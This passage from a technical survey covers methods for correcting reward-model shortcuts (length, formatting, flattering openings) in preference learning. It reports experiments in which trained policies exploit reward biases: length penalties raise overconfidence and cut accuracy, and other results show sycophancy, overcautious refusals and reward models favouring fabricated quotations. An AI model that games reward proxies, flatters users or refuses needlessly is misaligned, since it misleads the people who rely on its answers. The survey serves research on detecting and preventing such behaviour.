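| DPO, RRM | 43.3% | 52.5% | 1,723 |

RRM's answers were much shorter than those from the ordinary reward model, and they won more often even before the adjustment. This is fairly strong evidence, since language-model judges tend to favour long answers. RRM also beat ODIN, the two-output correction for length, although ODIN scored slightly higher on the conversation test MT-Bench (8.39 against 8.31).

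The ties made almost no difference, so nearly all the benefit came from pairs in which a prompt's own response is preferred to one taken from another prompt. Some of that benefit may have come from training on more than three times as much data. Liu and colleagues found that one pass through the data worked best, so repeating the original pairs would probably not have helped the ordinary model. But they didn't test adding the same number of new pairs of another kind.

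They also tested the method on the stock phrase they had planted in 10% of chosen responses. They inserted the phrase at random into 5% to 50% of Gemma's answers, so it was unrelated to quality, and had each reward model pick the best of 8 or 64. RRM picked answers with the phrase less often than the ordinary model did. The same was true of an emoji they had planted in training data that also contained planted bold text. These results appear only in charts.

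### Shortcuts that borrowed responses miss

RRM can't correct a shortcut that depends on how the response relates to the prompt. Suppose the user says that vinegar ruins kettles, and labellers prefer whichever answer agrees. Answers borrowed from a prompt about the sky neither agree nor disagree, so no added pair shows an agreeing answer losing to one that disagrees. The added pairs could even teach a reward model to favour responses that repeat the question, because a prompt's own responses usually repeat more of its words than borrowed ones do.

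The method can also discount too much, because some qualities matter even though they don't depend on the prompt. Its rules rank a dangerous answer about kettles above a harmless toast, and they label a safe and an unsafe borrowed response as equally good. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest filtering the added pairs with a separate safety model. Any damage in their experiments seems to have been small, since accuracy on safety prompts rose for the larger reward model and stayed the same for the smaller one.

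### Ties between equally good responses

Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, use a more controlled kind of tie. They take a chosen response, change only a feature that should not matter, and treat the two versions as equally good. During training, a coin toss decides which version counts as chosen. If m is the difference between the two scores, the average loss on such a pair is

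tie loss = −½ log σ(m) − ½ log σ(−m)

This is smallest when m is zero. Otherwise, training pushes m towards zero with a strength of ½ tanh(m/2), which grows with the size of m and then levels off.

In the stock-phrase example, suppose 100 pairs have the phrase in only one response, and that response wins 80 times. The reward for the phrase is then about 1.4. Adding 100 ties, in which a response with the phrase is paired with the same response without it, lowers the phrase's win rate to 65% and its reward to 0.62. With 300 ties, the reward is 0.30. More ties bring the reward closer to zero, but it never reaches zero because the original pairs remain in the data.

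Ties also avoid a problem with exact balancing. When a reward model already rewarded quality, balancing the generators gave it a new bias against the better generator. A tie can't do this, because its loss is lowest when the feature has no effect on the reward. If that is already true, the ties don't change the model.

The drawback is that the developer has to know which feature to change and be able to change it without affecting quality. RRM's ties don't require this knowledge, but the two borrowed responses in each tie differ in content as well as artefacts. Moya and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover such ties.

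### Choosing which ties to add

Some ties do more than others. If a model already gives both versions the same score, training on the pair achieves nothing. Moya and colleagues therefore calculate each tie's influence, which is how much a model's reliance on the irrelevant features would fall if the developer added that tie with a small weight and retrained. They define reliance as the average square of the part of the score difference that comes from those features. For a simple policy whose log-probabilities are weighted sums of features, the influence of a tie is

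influence = (β / 2N) × tanh(m / 2) × alignment

Here N is the number of ordinary pairs. The alignment term measures whether the tie moves the model in a direction that reduces its overall reliance on irrelevant features, once the other weights have readjusted. This matters because a response can have several irrelevant features, and correcting the score on one pair may reduce reliance on one feature but increase it on another. For small weights, the influence of a set of ties is the sum of their individual influences, so the best k ties are the k with the highest influence.

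Calculating the alignment takes a lot of computation and requires knowing how the model represents the irrelevant features. A simpler method is to pick the ties with the largest score differences, ignoring sign. Moya and colleagues prove that this is the best choice on average when only the scores are known, provided that the feature differences follow a normal distribution with the same pattern of variation as in the training data. A tie's expected influence is then proportional to m × tanh(m/2), where m is the size of its score difference. A tie with a difference of 2 therefore has about 76 times the expected influence of one with a difference of 0.2.

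They tested both rules by training a 1-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO on two artificial tasks, each with 5,000 ordinary pairs and 2,000 possible ties. In the first task, the model recommends one of two hotels. Price, distance and star rating determine the better hotel, but seven irrelevant details, such as lobby size, usually favour it too. In the second, the safe response is always the better one, and it usually contains more blue diamond emojis. Ties replace the irrelevant details in the first task and remove the diamonds in the second.

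The table shows accuracy on two kinds of held-out pairs. In the "reversed" pairs, the irrelevant features usually point to the worse response, while in the "uninformative" pairs they are unrelated to quality. The uninformative pairs are needed because a model that had learned the opposite shortcut would do well on the reversed ones.

| Ties added | Hotels: reversed | Hotels: uninformative | Emojis: reversed | Emojis: uninformative |
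|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 at random | 74.6% | 85.7% | 59.3% | 77.5% |
| 500 with the largest differences | 92.1% | 92.9% | 68.4% | 81.3% |
| All 2,000 | 95.3% | 95.8% | 75.5% | 84.0% |

Without ties, the hotel model was right on only 30.5% of the reversed pairs. Choosing 500 ties by score difference worked much better than choosing them at random, and the influence calculation, which takes more compute, did no better than this simple rule. Using all the ties gave the highest accuracy on both tasks, but selection needs fewer ties.

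Selecting ties saves computation only if the biased model already exists. Otherwise, a developer must first train on the 5,000 ordinary pairs to obtain the scores and then train again from the start on 5,500 examples. That makes 10,500 examples in total, compared with 7,000 for training once with every tie. Moya and colleagues point out that the biased model often will exist, because developers tend to discover a shortcut after training.

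Continuing to train the biased model worked better than starting again when there were few ties, but worse when there were many. With 100 ties, the continued hotel model reached 67.3% on reversed pairs, compared with 55.9% for a fresh one. With all 2,000, the continued model reached only 80.2%, compared with 95.3% for a fresh one. Its scores also became more sensitive to the irrelevant details, even though its accuracy had improved. Higher accuracy on pairs that reverse a shortcut therefore doesn't prove that a model relies on the shortcut less.

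DPO trains a policy, but Moya and colleagues evaluated these policies only by how they scored fixed responses, so the experiments don't show whether the policies would write fewer diamonds.

### Reweighting pairs during training

*DynaCF* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) changes how much each pair counts as training proceeds. Before training, it uses rules to write up to four variants of each chosen response, or up to six for code. The rules strip formatting, shorten repetitive text, remove filler and replace confident or flattering wording. A variant must share at least 55% of its tokens with the original. For maths and code, the minimum is higher and the variant must also keep every number.

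During training, the current reward model scores the chosen response, its variants and the rejected response. The method then calculates

sensitivity = average change in the score difference + μ × share of variants that lose to the rejected response

weight = max(0.1, 1 − sensitivity)

The constant μ sets the penalty for a reversed preference. Suppose the chosen response scores 2.0 and the rejected one 1.2, a difference of 0.8. Two variants of the chosen response score 1.7 and 1.5, so the difference shrinks by 0.3 and 0.5. The sensitivity is 0.4, and the pair gets a weight of 0.6 in the usual Bradley-Terry loss. Every pair has full weight for the first 5% of training, after which the method recalculates the weights as the model changes.

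The stock-phrase example gives an idea of how far this can reduce a shortcut. Suppose again that the phrase wins 80% of the pairs where it makes a difference, the reward model can detect nothing else, and the variants delete the phrase. If the phrase's reward is w, a pair with the phrase in the chosen response has a sensitivity of w and a weight of 1 − w. Pairs with the phrase in the rejected response keep their full weight, because the method alters only chosen responses. Training settles where

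w = log(4 × (1 − w))

which gives a reward of about 0.56, down from 1.4. At β = 0.2, the best policy would still use the phrase in about 65% of its responses, up from 10% in the reference policy.

Liu, Miao and colleagues trained reward models on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, starting from two sizes of Qwen3.

| Reward model | RM-Bench, hard set | RM-Bench, overall | RewardBench | RewardBench 2 |
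|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary | 41.3% | 69.0% | 83.2% | 63.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 50.0% | 73.1% | 85.5% | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary | 49.8% | 72.2% | 86.9% | 67.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 54.4% | 74.2% | 87.5% | 68.0% |

The gains are largest on the hard set, where style is misleading, as one would expect if the method weakens shortcuts. But the smaller model only reached chance accuracy on that set, and the larger model hardly improved on RewardBench 2. Liu, Miao and colleagues report no margins of error, so the smallest differences may be due to chance. They also did not train a policy against any of these reward models.

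The results depended on when and how often the weights were calculated. When Liu, Miao and colleagues calculated them once, before training, overall accuracy on RM-Bench was 66.4%, below the ordinary model's 69.0%. An untrained reward model has not yet learned any shortcuts, so its sensitivity is a poor guide to which pairs will later lead it to learn them. Calculating the weights once after the initial period gave 67.7%, and more frequent updates gave steadily better results.

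One weakness is that the weights depend on the scale of the rewards. If all score differences double during training, the measured change doubles too, and pairs lose weight even though the model relies on style no more than before. The method also adds computational overhead, which Liu, Miao and colleagues estimate at 12% to 13%, but they base this on how many calculations the hardware performed per hour. Training time could increase by more, because scoring the variants adds calculations.

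### Rewriting responses to control length

When a shortcut relies on a single known feature, developers can write new pairs that separate that feature from content. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) did this for length in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*. They sampled 50,000 pairs in which the chosen response was clearly longer, then had GPT-4o-mini write versions with the same content at a different length and versions with different content at the same length. A classifier checked that the same-content versions had preserved the original content.

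They then tested whether a reference reward model changed its preference when only the length differed. In 47% of the pairs, it did so for most of the variants. In those cases, if the model preferred long response A to short response B, they cut A to B's length and added a pair with B as the chosen response. They also added pairs in which A is chosen over an equally long version with worse content. The final training set had about 412,000 pairs.

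In the first kind of added pair, no person compared the shortened A with B, so the new label is correct only if the reference model judges content well once the lengths match. GPT-4o-mini may also have removed something useful when it shortened A.

The results are hard to reconcile. On pairs where people had preferred a much shorter response, the reward model's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%. Its average on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%, where guessing would give 50%. Yet Kim and colleagues report a large improvement in policies trained with PPO. The new policy's answers were 45% shorter than those of a policy trained on the original reward model, and its win rate against a Llama 2 model was 32.6%, up from 28.5%. Adjusted for length, the win rate rose from 19.0% to 37.2%. A reward model that barely beats guessing on a benchmark may still be useful for comparing one policy's answers,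 but the benchmark results give little reason to expect it.

### Keeping the pairs with the largest score differences

A developer can also discard pairs whose two responses get similar scores from a first reward model. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, argue that a single label is unreliable when labellers would be nearly evenly split. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, ranked the pairs by the size of the difference between the two responses' scores, and trained a new reward model on the pairs with the largest differences.

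The ranking picks out more reliable labels. GPT-4 agreed with 83% of the labels in the top fifth and with less than half of those in the bottom fifth. Policies trained with PPO also improved. A Llama 2 policy's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses rose from 80.1% with all the data to 89.8% with the top 60%, and a Mistral policy's rose from 64.3% with all the data to 75.0% with the top 50%. Lin and colleagues report the best of several cut-offs, which exaggerates the gains somewhat, but random samples of the data didn't produce similar improvements.

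Lin and colleagues did not test whether their filter affects shortcuts based on length or format, and it may make them worse. In Singhal and colleagues' experiments, the longer response had won in most of the pairs where the reward model was confident. Confidence-based truncation removed those pairs, but Lin and colleagues' filter would keep them. If the first reward model recognised only length, the filter would keep the pairs with the greatest differences in length and discard pairs of equal length, which are the ones that could teach the next model about content.

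Careful selection on a large scale doesn't guarantee a neutral reward model either. People and AI systems together curated the preference data for Skywork's second series of reward models, but these are among the models that penalised long correct answers on school maths problems.

### What each method costs

| Method | Effect on the original pairs | What it depends on | Test on a trained policy |
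|---|---|---|---|
| RRM | Keeps all, adds about 1.7 million | A first reward model to choose the added pairs | Yes, with DPO |
| Selective ties | Keeps all, adds up to 2,000 | A known feature and an already biased model | Trained with DPO, but judged only on fixed pairs |
| DynaCF | Keeps all, reduces some to a tenth of their weight | Rewriting rules and the model in training | No, benchmarks only |
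| Length rewriting | Trains on 412,000 new pairs | GPT-4o-mini, a classifier and a reference reward model | Yes, with PPO |
| Largest differences | Discards 40% to 60% in the best runs | A first reward model | Yes, with PPO and DPO, but not for shortcuts |

A method can lose useful information even if it keeps every pair. Training on ties teaches a reward model to give the altered feature no value, which is right for blue diamonds but wrong for a list that makes instructions easier to follow. DynaCF treats a change in score after a response's structure is removed as a sign of a shortcut, even though the score should fall if people preferred the response partly for its clear structure. It then reduces the weight of the whole pair, so the reward model also learns less from anything the pair shows about accuracy.

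Bias in the filtering model matters less when the developer already knows the right answer. Two versions of a response that differ only in blue diamonds should score the same, so any difference is an error, and a more biased model makes the useful ties easier to find. RRM's filter works in much the same way, since an answer about kettles should beat a birthday toast when the question is about kettles. Lin and colleagues' filter has no known right answer to check against, so a large score difference may mean that one response is clearly better or that the first reward model relies heavily on a shortcut.

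The methods are hard to rank because their developers tested them on different models and built their own versions of rival methods. For example, when Liu and colleagues trained policies with ODIN for comparison, it raised the length-adjusted win rate from 33.5% to 48.3%. When Kim and colleagues did the same, ODIN gave 12.2%, compared with 19.0% for the ordinary reward model.

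## A length penalty that made a model overconfident

Developers usually test a correction by checking whether the targeted shortcut has weakened, but the policy may also change in ways they don't measure. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth and colleagues trained policies with a length penalty and also measured their accuracy, stated confidence and sycophancy. The answers became shorter, but with the largest penalty the policy got many more trivia questions wrong and its stated confidence rose slightly.

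They call this bias substitution, meaning that a correction weakens one shortcut and the policy exploits another. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can do harm, but weaker evidence that the policy switched from one shortcut to another.

### Penalising length during training

The starting policy was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The reward came from Skywork's Llama 8B reward model, and the prompts came from UltraFeedback.

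Lamparth and colleagues trained the policies with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm from 2024. For each prompt, the policy writes a group of answers, four in this experiment. The algorithm then calculates an advantage for each one:

advantage = (answer's reward − group's average reward) / group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely. The usual KL penalty still applies. PPO, the algorithm in Singhal and colleagues' experiments, normally needs an extra model to predict the expected reward, but GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

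The length penalty changes the reward to

r(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

At λ = 8, each extra 50 tokens costs 4 points. The invented group below shows how this can reverse the direction of training.

| Length in tokens | Reward model's score | Advantage with no penalty | Reward at λ = 8 | Advantage at λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 10 | −1.2 | −2.0 | 1.0 |
| 180 | 11 | −0.4 | −3.4 | 0.3 |
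| 200 | 12 | 0.4 | −4.0 | 0.0 |
| 250 | 13 | 1.2 | −7.0 | −1.4 |

The penalty changes which answer training makes more likely, from the longest to the shortest. If that answer is short because it leaves out a caveat, the policy also learns to leave out caveats.

The experiment used λ values of 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each, making 12 training runs of 600 steps.

### Shorter answers, more mistakes

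The main test used 1,000 factual questions from TriviaQA. The policy gave an answer and the probability that it was correct, and Claude Haiku 4.5 judged whether the answer matched the known one. The calibration error in the table is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, after sorting the answers into ten groups by confidence. The AUC measures how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

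Lamparth and colleagues also tested the policies on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions. They measured sycophancy by how often a policy changed a correct answer to a wrong one after the user questioned it.

| Measure | Starting model | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 | 95% interval at λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 | 161 to 179 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% | 60% to 63% |
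| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% | 29% to 52% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% | 82% to 85% |
| Calibration error, in points | 26 | 25 | 30 | 41 | 32 to 50 |
| AUC of stated confidence | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.62 to 0.69 |
| Correct answers abandoned | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% | 54% to 66% |

Policies trained without the length penalty, for the same number of steps on the same prompts, ended up about as accurate and as confident as the starting model. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that reinforcement learning against this reward model makes the policy overconfident even without the penalty.

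The model became more overconfident mostly because its accuracy fell. Between λ = 0 and λ = 8, the gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43. The drop in accuracy accounts for 15 of those points, and the rise in confidence accounts for the other 4.

The accuracy figure at λ = 8 is also imprecise. With 1,000 questions, sampling error alone would give an interval of about 3 points either way, so the much wider interval suggests the four runs differed substantially. The drop is still statistically significant.

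The size of the penalty seems to matter. At λ = 4, answers were about as long as the starting model's, so the penalty roughly cancelled the lengthening that training would have caused. The changes in confidence and accuracy were not clearly significant, which Lamparth and colleagues attribute to having only four seeds. That may be right, but the results also fit the explanation that cancelling the extra length does little harm and the damage comes from making answers much shorter than the starting model's.

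The MMLU score may have held steady because the policy only has to choose a letter. The steady score shows that the penalty didn't damage every kind of question answering, but it doesn't explain what went wrong on TriviaQA. For example, the policy may have refused more often, but the experiment didn't measure refusals.

### Why removing one reward can change another feature

A simple mathematical model shows how a length correction can raise confidence. Suppose that length and confidence follow a joint Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution across the reference policy's answers. Measure each as a number of standard deviations from its average, and let the reward be a × length + b × confidence. The best policy, given by the formula in the first section, then keeps the same distribution but with a different mean:

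shift in mean = (covariance matrix × reward weights) / β

The covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how the two vary together. If their correlation is ρ, this gives

shift in length = (a + ρb) / β

shift in confidence = (ρa + b) / β

Hedging makes an answer longer and less confident, so length and confidence may well be negatively correlated. The table shows what happens when a developer removes the reward for length, with ρ = −0.5, β = 1, a = 1 and b = 0.5. It also gives the results for a positive correlation.

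| Correlation | Reward for length | Shift in length | Shift in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | −0.25 | 0.5 |
| +0.5 | 1 | 1.25 | 1.0 |
| +0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When length and confidence are negatively correlated, longer answers tend to hedge, so the reward for length lowers confidence by 0.5. This cancels the 0.5 increase from the reward for confidence. Removing the reward for length therefore raises confidence by 0.5. When the correlation is positive, both rewards raise confidence, and removing the one for length lowers it from 1.0 to 0.5. In this case, the correction weakens the policy's use of both shortcuts.

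The reward for confidence is 0.5 in every row, so a developer who examined only the corrected reward model would find no new preference for confidence.

The formula is also a problem for the idea that the policy has switched shortcuts. Removing the reward for length changes confidence by −ρa/β, which doesn't depend on b. If the reward model doesn't reward confidence (b = 0) and the correlation is −0.5, confidence starts 0.5 below the reference policy's level and returns to that level after the correction. Confidence rises by the same 0.5, but the policy isn't exploiting a reward for confidence, because there isn't one.

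In the experiment, the penalty at λ = 8 made answers shorter than the starting model's, as if a had become negative. Confidence ended slightly above the starting model's level, but this does not by itself show that the reward model favoured confidence. Shorter answers are more confident, so with a = −1 and b = 0, confidence would still rise to 0.5 above the reference policy's level.

Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that they did not directly test whether the policy came to rely more on confidence to earn reward. They suggest measuring how reward varies with stated confidence among answers to the same prompt, after accounting for length.

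Other evidence makes it plausible that the reward model favoured confidence. *One Bias After Another* reports a bias towards overconfidence in reward models, including the one used in this experiment. Leng and colleagues (2025) found that reward models scored a response higher when the confidence figure added to it was higher and the rest of the text was unchanged.

### Whether real features move together

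The direction of the side effect depends on the correlation in the reference policy's answers, and a developer can't assume what that correlation is. Lamparth and colleagues measured one such correlation, between length and sycophancy, in 14,375 responses from eight language models. The models were responding to posts on a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had judged all of these posters to be at fault.

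Responses that endorsed the poster's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after accounting for differences between models and posts. A length penalty could therefore favour endorsement. But when the researchers measured sycophancy by each model's separate one-word verdict, they found no reliable link with length.

Beigi and colleagues (2026), by contrast, found that optimising a policy to exploit a reward for either verbosity or sycophancy increased the other too, so penalising length might reduce sycophancy. In the GRPO experiment, sycophancy showed no clear trend, but the intervals were too wide to rule out a change of several points.

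### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the policies a developer would get with and without it. They check whether true quality changed and whether any irrelevant feature besides the targeted one changed.

| Change in true quality | No other irrelevant feature changes | Another irrelevant feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Successful correction | Success with a side effect |
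| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Overcorrection may happen because the correction is too strong, in which case a weaker version could help. It may also happen because the correction removes something informative, such as the useful detail in longer answers, in which case even a weak version does harm.

The paper treats TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of true quality and confidence as irrelevant to it, so the result at λ = 8 counts as harmful bias substitution. Without the confidence measurement, the same result would have looked like overcorrection.

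This label doesn't establish that higher confidence made the answers less accurate. The penalty may have discouraged some habit that helps the policy find the right answer, while confidence rose separately. The label also applies whether confidence rises or falls. In the Gaussian example with a positive correlation, confidence falls, which a developer would probably welcome, but the label still applies because another irrelevant feature has changed.

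The outcome can also depend on which responses the developer uses to fit the correction. In a second mathematical example, the reward falls with length among short answers and rises with length among longer ones. If the developer uses responses of average length, the correction removes a reward for length, and true quality falls by 0.10. If the responses are 1.5 standard deviations shorter on average, the correction removes a penalty on length instead, and true quality rises by 0.14. The original reward model and reference policy are the same in both cases.

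### Why a fixed test cannot tell the outcomes apart

Reward model benchmarks usually score a fixed set of responses. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no such score can always distinguish a successful correction from bias substitution or overcorrection, even if the developer knows the true quality of every response in the set.

The proof extends the Gaussian example to three features: length, confidence and quality. The reward gives each a weight of 1, and the correction removes the weight on length. Four developers use the corrected reward model, each with a different reference policy. In the table below, β = 1, and the correlations between length and confidence have the opposite signs from those in the proof, so that confidence rises.

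| Reference policy | Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| B | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| C | −0.5 | +0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Harmful bias substitution |
| D | 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

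All four developers have the same two reward models and the same test responses, so any score they calculate from these will be the same. The outcomes differ because the features are correlated differently in each reference policy's answers, and the test contains no information about that. Adding more prompts or features to the test doesn't help if the new responses are also unrelated to the policy.

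Scores based only on rankings also don't measure the size of reward differences. If a correction halves every difference, the reward model still ranks every pair the same way, so its accuracy doesn't change. But in the Gaussian example, the best policy moves only half as far. This matters less for GRPO, which divides by each group's standard deviation and so cancels a uniform change of scale.

The theorem has an exception when the test responses come from the reference policy itself. A developer who knows β can then estimate the result of training by weighting each response by exp(r/β), as in the formula for the best policy. This works poorly when training favours responses that the reference policy rarely produces. At β = 0.2, for example, a response that scores 3 points higher gets about 3 million times the weight, so a few responses can determine the whole estimate.

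### What measuring the trained policy adds

According to a second theorem, a developer can identify the outcome by comparing answers from the policies trained with and without the correction. The developer needs the average quality of each policy's answers and the average level of every irrelevant feature in those answers. In the table above, these averages distinguish policies A to D.

This result follows almost directly from the definitions, since the classification consists of changes in those same averages. It is useful in practice because it shows that a higher win rate does not rule out side effects. Policies A and B both improve by 0.5, but only measuring confidence reveals the side effect in B.

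The measurements are harder to obtain than one might expect from the theorem. TriviaQA has known answers, but developers mostly use RLHF for tasks without them, and a language model acting as judge may share the reward model's biases. An average can also hide changes in confidence if half of a policy's answers become more confident and the other half become less confident by the same amount.

Because every measurement has some error, Lamparth and colleagues treat changes within the margin of error as no change. That margin is wider in a small experiment, so a developer who tests confidence on 50 questions is less likely to detect a 4-point rise than one who tests it on 1,000.

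The conclusion also covers only the features the developer measures. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) examined the same Skywork reward model and found that it rewarded 10 of 17 candidate features that a language-model judge disliked. These included triple spaces between words, invented supporting details and a fabricated quotation from a named official. Their tests used rewritten responses, so they don't show that a trained policy would learn these features. But a developer who tracked only length, confidence and sycophancy could miss the extra spaces, the invented details and the fabricated quotation.

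### Thirty published methods

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in preference learning. None reported enough evidence to show that a correction had succeeded without changing another irrelevant feature.

In five of the works, true quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence came from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests, including the one in which the LOESS correction left new length biases within prompts. Another 12 works reported better policy results but did not track a stated set of other irrelevant features. The remaining 13 did not measure how the quality of the policy's answers changed.

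No work in the survey measured the policy's confidence, even though many of the methods target length and a length penalty discourages hedging.

The survey shows that evidence is missing, not that the methods failed. The 12 works with better policies may include several complete successes. The standard is also strict, since it requires measurements that few researchers had reason to make before Lamparth and colleagues proposed it.

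### How common the problem might be

The GRPO experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts, so it can't show how often length penalties cause harm or whether a larger model would respond the same way.

Miao and colleagues (2025) provide some independent evidence. They trained three other language models with PPO and a similar length penalty, but used a different reward model. The policies' win rates still declined late in training, and some of their answers were overcautious refusals. The researchers gave examples of these refusals but did not compare how often penalised and unpenalised policies refused, so the penalty may not have caused them.

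*Side effects of length penalty in RL*, a write-up by Luc Feron and a co-author, reports a more reassuring result. They used GRPO with a length penalty to train Qwen3-4B and Nemotron-Nano-8B on maths problems. The policies showed some laziness and shortcuts, but nothing the researchers considered very worrying. In a test that added hints to multiple-choice questions, the models' written reasoning was more faithful after training, meaning more open about using the hint. The penalty applied to the reasoning before an answer, and maths answers are easy to check, so these results may not carry over to open-ended answers scored by a reward model.

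The theorem doesn't establish how often each of the four outcomes occurs either. It shows only that they can share the same test score. In an abstract for the International Conference on Machine Learning, Lamparth and colleagues wrote that the outcomes "produce identical observables" on fixed data. The proof supports only the weaker wording in their full paper, that the outcomes "can produce" them.

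Scores on fixed tests partly predict how good the resulting policies will be. Wen and colleagues (2025) trained ten reward models with different amounts of label noise and optimised policies against them. Reward models with higher accuracy on RewardBench tended to produce better policies, as judged by the other reward models. The rank correlation was 0.75 for best-of-N selection and 0.61 for PPO. A benchmark can therefore help a developer avoid a poor reward model, but it can't show whether correcting one bias has made the policy worse in another way.

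## How to test a reward model for shortcuts

A developer can look for shortcuts in the preference pairs, in the reward model's scores and in the resulting policy. The four steps below are ordered from least effort to most. To show how they fit together, this section applies them to an invented dataset of 10,000 preference pairs for a general-purpose assistant. The developer has kept another 2,000 pairs for testing.

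### Step 1: Guess the labels without judging quality

The developer starts by trying to predict the preference labels with simple rules that ignore quality. One familiar rule picks the longer response, and another picks the response from the generator that usually wins. Others pick the response that has a certain format or phrase. A small classifier that reads both responses but not the prompt can combine many such clues.

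The table applies four rules to the example. When the two responses don't differ in a rule's feature, the rule makes no prediction, and the accuracy column counts the pair as half right. The last column uses log(q / (1 − q)), the reward from a reward model that could detect only the rule's feature.

| Pick the response that | Pairs with a guess | Correct guesses | Accuracy, all pairs | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
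| Is longer | 10,000 | 5,800 (58%) | 58.0% | 0.32 |
| Comes from the usual winner | 8,000 | 4,400 (55%) | 54.0% | 0.20 |
| Contains bold text | 3,000 | 1,650 (55%) | 51.5% | 0.20 |
| Opens with "Great question!" | 600 | 450 (75%) | 51.5% | 1.10 |

Overall accuracy is misleading for rare features. The rules for bold text and for the opening phrase both score 51.5%, but the phrase would earn more than five times as much reward as bold text. Sorting the rules by overall accuracy would put the most worrying one at the bottom of the list.

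Benchmarks also need to be checked for shortcuts. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) point out in *reWordBench* that in every maths problem in RewardBench, the correct response puts its final answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong response puts it under an "Answer" heading, so a rule that looked only at the format would get all of these problems right. When they swapped the two formats, reward models' accuracy could fall from over 95% to 73%.

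The audit can't show whether a reward model will use a pattern, or whether annotators preferred responses with that pattern because they were better. For example, the generator that writes "Great question!" may also write better answers. The audit can also miss a feature that is equally common in chosen and rejected responses, as lists were in the preference data for Eisenstein and colleagues' ensembles. The developer therefore keeps all 10,000 pairs, trains a reward model on them and examines the four features in the next step.

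### Step 2: Edit the responses and score them again

The most direct way to test whether a reward model uses a feature is to change the feature and measure how the score changes. The developer adds "Great question!" to the start of 400 test responses, and the average score rises by 0.9. Adding "Hello there!", a control with the same number of words and the same punctuation, raises it by 0.1. About 0.8 of the increase therefore comes from the wording.

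To check whether this is enough to change rankings, the developer adds the phrase to the rejected response in every test pair. The reward model's accuracy falls from 70% to 51%, compared with 68% when the developer adds the control instead.

### Why an edit changes more than its target

Few features are as easy to isolate as a fixed opening. Turning a list into prose requires connecting words, so the response gets longer. If a language model does the rewriting, it may also soften a claim, drop a detail or leave traces of its own style. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, the score changes by

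change in score = Σ (weight of feature) × (change in feature)

where the sum covers every feature that the edit altered. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for a list and 0.01 points for each word. Removing a list and adding 40 words changes the score by −0.5 + 0.4 = −0.1, so the developer might wrongly conclude that the list hardly matters.

*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) describes the same difficulty. Ravuru and Srivastava had a language model remove suspect patterns from sentence pairs without changing the correct label. One rewrite, aimed at a contrast between absolute words such as "all" and "no one", removed four suspect patterns at once. They treat the effect of such an edit as an upper limit on what each pattern contributes. This is right if all the patterns push the prediction in the same direction, but in the list example the edit understates the effect.

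A developer can reduce the problem by counting the other features before and after each edit and using more than one kind of edit. Deleting only the list markers adds no words, so it would lower the score by the full 0.5. With many edits of different kinds, the developer can regress the changes in score on the changes in all the features. Comparing two rewrites with each other, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, helps cancel out the rewriter's style.

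### Rewrites that keep the meaning

Another test makes superficial edits to both responses and checks whether the reward model still prefers the same one. Wu and colleagues built such a test from RewardBench, using 28 kinds of edit. Some follow fixed templates, such as putting ten quotation marks on each side of the text. Others imitate everyday noise with typos, paraphrases by a language model, or translation into Spanish and back. A third group targets code, maths and safety. One edit in this group adds the comment "bad" after every line of both programs, which doesn't change what either program does.

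Tests for shortcuts compare rankings because few edits leave quality exactly the same. Adding quotation marks to both responses may make them slightly worse, but by about the same amount, so their order should not change.

Wu and colleagues tested ten leading reward models, and all of them lost accuracy, in many cases falling below chance. Seven were ordinary scoring models, and the most accurate of these on the original benchmark lost its lead under 18 of the 28 edits. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) later used the same benchmark to compare its own reward models with RRM, the method that borrows responses from other prompts.

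Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of the paraphrases by hand, so some may not preserve the meaning. This kind of test also misses any bias that favors the same response before and after the edit. A reward model that always picked the longer response would pass most of these tests, because adding the same characters to both responses doesn't change which is longer. A developer therefore also needs edits that change only one response.

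### Swapping the prompt

A reward model should need the prompt to judge a response. To test this, the developer keeps both responses in each test pair but replaces the prompt with one from another pair. For example, a reward model might pick the originally chosen response 70% of the time with the right prompt and 60% with the wrong one. Guessing would get 50%, so about half of the model's advantage over guessing doesn't depend on the prompt.

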